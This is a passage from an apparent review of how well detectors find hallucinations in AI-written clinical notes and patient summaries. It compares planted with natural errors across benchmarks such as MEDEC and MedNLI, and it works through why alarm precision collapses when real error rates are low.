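| SummaC, simpler version | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Claude counts the errors | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Claude lists the errors | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Fact alignment by Claude | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Fact alignment by BioBERT | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Claude looks up the note's facts in the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

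(High severity covers everything except errors about age and sex. BioBERT is a small model trained on biomedical text.)

FENICE had the best score on planted errors, so anyone choosing a detector by those scores alone might have picked it, but it scored almost zero on natural errors. BN and colleagues suspect that it responded to the heavy rewriting of the transcripts.

The paper concludes that success on planted errors does not reliably predict success on natural ones. Across all 19 methods, the planted and natural scores correlate at about 0.65, so the planted set did carry some information. But most of that correlation comes from the three versions of fact alignment. Without them, it is about 0.3, which with 16 methods could easily be chance.

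Fact alignment is also the best argument for using planted errors, because BN and colleagues developed it on the planted set and it worked fairly well on the natural one. But a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the number of errors, and the margins of error are wide. Alignment by Claude, for example, scored 0.36 ± 0.11. A detector can also get the count right while flagging the wrong claims. If longer notes contain more errors and also attract more flags, that alone would produce some correlation.

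The result may not extend beyond medicine. On a set of news summaries, AlignScore did best, with 0.28, while fact alignment scored between 0.13 and 0.19. Using the full transcript made the scores worse, although BN and colleagues had expected it to help because a list of facts loses context.

### MEDEC plants two kinds of error

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), the best-known collection of planted errors in clinical notes, contains 3,848 texts, each either correct or with exactly one wrong sentence. The error concerns a diagnosis, a treatment, a drug, the next step in care or the organism causing an infection. The detector gets no source document. It has to classify the text as correct or incorrect, find the wrong sentence if there is one, and correct it.

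Most of the texts are exam questions that annotators turned into short case descriptions by writing in either the correct answer or a wrong one, which became the error. The other 488 are notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Medical students put errors into half of these notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

Detecting the two kinds of error takes different skills. In the invented note about the woman with pneumonia, the claim that azithromycin doesn't affect the QT interval resembles an exam-based error, because nothing else in the note conflicts with it and a reader has to know the pharmacology. "She has no history of diabetes" resembles a hospital-note error. It conflicts with her diagnosis and her metformin, so a careful reader with little medical knowledge could notice it. A single MEDEC score therefore combines medical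 knowledge with the ability to spot contradictions within a note. It doesn't measure how well a model checks a note against a source. If the note also claimed that she has high blood pressure, that would contradict neither medical knowledge nor the rest of the note, and MEDEC provides no record to check it against.

The table shows how often models and two doctors were right about whether a text contained an error. The last column shows how often they also handled the sentence correctly in the hospital notes:

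| | All texts | Exam-based | Hospital notes | Hospital notes, right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 67.5% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 72.9% | 57.6% | 47.9% |
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 81.3% | 76.0% | 41.8% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.3% |

Errors appear in 51.3% of the test texts, so a model that flagged every text would score 51.3%. The doctors read only 569 of the 925 texts, so the comparison with the models is approximate.

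Whether the exam-based texts or the hospital notes were harder depended on who was checking. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that o1-preview did better on the exam-based texts because similar material is public and the model may have trained on it, whereas the hospital notes were private. The model may also be worse at spotting contradictions, or more likely to flag the wording of real notes as an error. Doctor 1 often recognised that a hospital note contained an error but chose the wrong sentence, an understandable mistake when two statements conflict and nothing outside the note can settle which is false.

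The two models also behave very differently, though their overall accuracy differs by less than three points. The reported recall and accuracy imply that o1-preview flagged about 95% of the texts with errors, but also 62% of the correct ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 63% of the texts with errors and 22% of the correct ones.

Some planted "errors" are debatable. One text describes a woman with heartburn, weakness and mild anaemia, and the planted sentence reports a stool test for hidden blood. The reference answer is a referral for endoscopy. Doctor 2 and Claude found nothing wrong, Doctor 1 wanted a test for HPV (the virus behind most cervical cancer), and several GPT models objected to her vitamin B12. The stool test may be the wrong answer on an exam, but that doesn't make a note recording it false.

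These scores date from 2024 and probably understate what current models can do. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested GPT-5 on all three tasks, and *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) added results for Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the first task. Warner and colleagues also included MEDEC in their tests of 61 models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 led their two overall rankings, but those rankings combine many tasks and don't show how well either model finds errors in notes.

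The data has limits that newer models don't remove. *MEDIC* (2024) lists having only one error per note as a weakness, since real notes can contain several. *MedErrBench* (2026), a multilingual successor, argues that research on medical error detection depends too heavily on MEDEC, which covers one language and few types of error.

### Marking the errors in patient summaries

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied natural errors in letters that tell patients in plain language what happened in hospital. Each letter summarised the "brief hospital course" from a Boston hospital's records, which averaged about 550 words. Two final-year medical students marked by hand every unsupported, contradicted or incorrect stretch of words in 100 letters by doctors and 100 by Llama 2 and GPT-4. They did not count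 general advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, as an error.

The students marked 286 unsupported passages in the doctors' letters and 114 in the models'. The doctors' additions may still be true, because a doctor may know things that the hospital course omits, and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that most of them shouldn't count as errors. But a model trained on such letters also learns to add things. Llama 2 averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary after training on 100 original letters, and 1.55 when the students first removed the unsupported parts from the same letters.

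Many natural errors were small. In one generated letter, the pneumonia became "mild", and the patient was told to raise her metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day. Even the students often disagreed, and both had independently marked only 59% of the errors in the final labels for the generated letters.

GPT-4 did badly at finding these errors. With its best prompt, it had a precision of 0.13 and a recall of 0.22 on the generated letters, for an F1 of 0.16. MedCat, a program that looks for medical terms that appear in the summary but not in the source, had an F1 of only 0.06. About seven of every eight of GPT-4's flags were wrong, which would make it a poor warning system, although finding the exact words is harder than judging a whole answer and GPT-4 is an old model.

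A poor detector can still help to train a better summariser. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, returned to the same task with a small Llama 3.1 model. A detector flags parts of a draft, and the model revises them. In a second version, the model learns from pairs of drafts and revisions to prefer the revised text. Clinicians who didn't know which system had written which summary counted the hallucinations:

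| Method | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 29 |
| Trained on doctors' letters | 57 |
| Revises without a detector | 31 |
| Revises with a prompted detector | 22 |
| Learns from MedCat-guided revisions | 15 |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 36 |

The best result came from MedCat, the detector with an F1 of 0.06 in the earlier study. Unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8, probably because MedCat can detect a drug or disease that the source never mentions but not a false statement about one that it does mention.

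### Reversed conclusions and shifted cut-offs

Planted errors can also differ in kind from natural ones. *MedHal-Loc* had three language models mark the wrong words in 40 false answers from MedHallu. The models agreed closely (average F1 0.87), but a human expert who checked 18 of the markings accepted only one fully and another in part. Most of these answers reversed the whole conclusion, so there was no separate wrong phrase to mark. *MedHal-Loc* calls these errors "natural", although a model wrote them because researchers asked for false answers.

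*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited answers about European heart guidelines. Experts confirmed 59 flagged items as hallucinations. Of these, 25 had a wrong numerical threshold, 14 got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong, and eight misstated its formal grade. Most were close to what the guideline says. A detector that can spot a reversed conclusion may still miss a cut-off of 140 where the guideline has 130.

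### Recognising planted sentences without reading the source

People asked to write false statements fall into habits, and a program can learn those habits instead of the task. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) showed this in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*. They trained fastText, a basic text classifier, to sort the clinicians' statements in MedNLI into the three labels without seeing the premise, the sentence from the patient's notes paired with each statement.

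Guessing would give an F1 of 33.3. The classifier scored 62.6 on the test set without ever seeing what the statements were about. Romanov and Shivade, who built MedNLI, had already reported 61.9 for a similar program, but they hadn't identified the clues. Herlihy and Rudinger found several:

| Label | Typical content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | A more general word for something in the premise | "antibiotic" for clindamycin |
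| Possibly true | A common condition or a likely cause | smoking, obesity |
| Definitely false | A sign of good health | normal heart rhythm, no history of falls |

The patients in MedNLI were in intensive care, so a doctor who needed a false statement could simply write that something was normal. Statements that negated the premise or reported a healthy finding were definitely false 84% of the time. A program could reject "the patient has normal kidney function" without reading the record and would usually be right on MedNLI, but on summaries of healthy people it would reject many true statements.

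Herlihy and Rudinger then used an algorithm to separate out the pairs that simple classifiers label easily. On the difficult pairs that remained, the classifier that did not see the premise scored 0.40, down from 0.63 on the full set and barely above the 0.37 from always choosing the most common label. Giving the classifier the premise as well lowered its score on the full set to 0.51, which suggests that its success had little to do with reading comprehension.

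Any study could easily check its detector by running it with the source hidden. The detector that lost only 1% of its F1 on HaluEval's answers without the source would have failed this check. Removing facts from the transcript, as BN and colleagues did, protects against clues in the note's wording but not against clues in the transcript, which a model rewrote more heavily when it removed more facts.

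Detectors trained on planted errors can still catch real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that a language model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers. The results barely changed when the errors came from two other models instead. The researchers then searched 1,161 real reviews by hand and found 20 genuine hallucinations. Their best detector caught all 20. With so few cases, its true recall could be as low as about 85%, which would still be good. But it also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the reviews without a hallucination, so most of its flags would be false when real errors are this rare.

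### How rare natural errors are

Asgari and colleagues provide the most careful count for clinical notes. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations in primary care, using 18 different set-ups with 25 notes each. Fifty doctors took part in the checking. At least two compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Of these, 84 were major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. (The study's omission rate is a share of the 49,590 transcript sentences instead.)

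All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. The hallucination rate also varied widely with the set-up. When GPT-4 extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, compared with three in 25 notes written with one of the best prompts. If these notes were of average length, the rates were about 7.5% and 0.4% of sentences.

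Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Part of that range may come from whether a study counts sentences or whole notes. A note in the Tortus study has about 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences had errors and the errors fell at random, 35% of notes would have at least one.

### What an alarm is worth when errors are rare

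Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong sentences and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. In 10,000 sentences with an error rate of 1.47%, it would do this:

| | Wrong sentences | Correct sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 132 | 493 | 625 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 9,360 | 9,375 |
| Total | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |

Only 132 of the 625 alarms are correct, a precision of 21%. On a test set where half the sentences are wrong, the same detector would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, a precision of 95%. About half the items in MEDEC and MedHallu contain errors, so precision on those tests is a poor guide to precision in a clinic.

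The general formula is

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of sentences that are wrong, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of correct sentences that it flags. With r = 0.90 and f = 0.05, precision depends on p like this:

| Share of sentences that are wrong | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in many test sets | 95% |
| 7.5%, the worse GPT-4 set-up | 59% |
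| 1.47%, the average | 21% |
| 0.4%, the better set-up | 7% |

A hospital that improves its summariser will therefore see its alarms get worse, even though the detector hasn't changed.

At the average rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about 578 sentences and 36 alarms. About eight alarms would be real, and three or four of those would concern a major error. Checking all 36 would take 12 minutes at 20 seconds each. That could be worthwhile, since the doctor would find 90% of the errors by rereading 6% of the text, and only about one in 640 unflagged sentences would be wrong. But with about four false alarms for every real one, the doctor may start to dismiss them unread. About one error a day would also go unflagged, in text that now appears to have been checked.

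A recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% are generous figures if they come from planted errors. If the detector caught only half of the errors models make by themselves, precision would drop to 13%. Cutting false alarms improves precision more than raising recall does. At the average error rate, a detector with 90% recall would have to flag fewer than 1.4% of correct sentences for half of its alarms to be right.

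The detector in *HalluPeer* shows the same effect on real text. It found all 20 hallucinations, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. If the hallucinations were in 20 different reviews, that rate means about 252 false alarms, so roughly 7% of its alarms were right.

Alarms were correct more often in the audit of heart-guideline answers, where 284 of 606 were true hallucinations. Another 235 were mistakes by the verifier. The remaining 87 were harder to classify, because the answer departed from one source but reflected another, or matched a different version of the guideline. Many items were flagged in more than one of the experiment's four arms. When each flagged item is counted once, 59 of 160 (37%) were hallucinations. Items flagged in all four arms were hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in only one. A clinician with time to check only a few alarms could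 start with the items flagged in all four.
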